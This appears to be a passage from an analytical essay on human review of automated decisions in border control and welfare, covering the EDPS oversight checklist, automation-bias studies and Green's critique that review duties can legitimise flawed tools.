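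Appeals provide an incomplete outside check on officers' decisions. If tribunals overturn far more refusals where the officer agreed with a flag than refusals without one, the agency has a reason to investigate. But people without money or a lawyer often don't appeal, and people who were wrongly approved never do. A tribunal may also reach a different result because it heard new evidence, so a reversal doesn't necessarily mean the officer made a mistake.

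The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends several of these measures to EU institutions, which include Frontex. It suggests tracking how often reviewers detect errors and how often they override the system, and reporting the figures to management. It also calls for planted anomalies, regular tests of how staff decide without the software, and audits of a sample of logged decisions, both positive and negative. The checklist is a voluntary self-assessment tool.

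### What good review requires

In its 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS adopts four conditions from a study by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the job. The EDPS's examples suggest that organisations often fail to meet the last two.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared questions from their superiors. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which sent people demands to repay welfare benefits, staff could check each debt, but managers cared more about how many notices went out. Better software would not have given the Polish advisers more freedom or the Australian staff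 better targets.

The EU AI Act relies heavily on officials understanding what a system's output means. Explaining the output can help a visa officer find a mistake, but it can also make a bad recommendation sound sensible. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when the software recommended the wrong drug and added a short, easily understood explanation. Other research found that simple explanations reduced overreliance when the task was difficult.

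Experts also miss machine errors. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

The evidence for training is more encouraging when the training includes failures. The EDPS cites research in which people who saw a system make mistakes during training later showed less automation bias. For border officers, that would mean practising on real false matches and bad flags as well as being warned about them. Practice without feedback may do little. In The Parliament Magazine, a group of researchers reported that people in an experiment did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. The researchers also noted that oversight sometimes succeeds, as when child welfare specialists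 corrected an algorithm's bad advice, and argued that the AI Act should require oversight to be tested.

Under the checklist, reviewers should also have a maximum workload per shift and do no other tasks while reviewing. They should rotate between tasks so they do not become careless, and be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a wider fault. For the most serious decisions, a second person should judge the case independently.

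### Can a duty of review make matters worse?

These experiments strengthen Green's warning that oversight rules can legitimise flawed tools. He adds that people who override an algorithm often make the decision worse, as the reviewers in the second visa office did. An agency with such reviewers can still answer its critics by pointing to a trained official, without having to defend the tool.

The experiments also give some support to the reply that he is describing bad review. Specialist examiners beat ordinary staff by 21 percentage points on the same lists of faces, and combining the separate judgements of people and algorithms works well. An agency could select reviewers for aptitude, let them see failures, collect their first judgements and give them enough time, so it would be odd to abandon human review because agencies have organised it badly.

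The reply is right about face matching, where researchers know what good performance looks like and have some idea how to achieve it. It is much weaker for risk scores, because agencies can improve the conditions of review but usually cannot tell whether reviewers' decisions have become more accurate. Green's charge about legitimacy also still holds, since an agency can point to its officials whether or not it has paid for any of these improvements.

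Green would require an agency to justify a tool before using it, and the experiments suggest how it could do so. The agency could take several hundred old or invented cases with known answers and compare the accuracy of officials alone, the software alone, and officials who have seen the software's output. If officials who saw the output did worse than the software alone, the agency could no longer present them as a safeguard against the software's errors, and would have to change their role or give them better evidence. If they did worse than officials alone, the agency could not justify the tool on grounds of accuracy.

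The EDPS comes close to Green on one point. In its checklist, it advises against using a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm until the system's makers have dealt with the risk. Passenger screening is unlikely to meet that standard, because reviewers have had to reject more than four in five hits. The Court of Justice treated those reviewers as a reason to let the screening continue, but under the EDPS checklist, so many rejections would be a reason to repair the software first.
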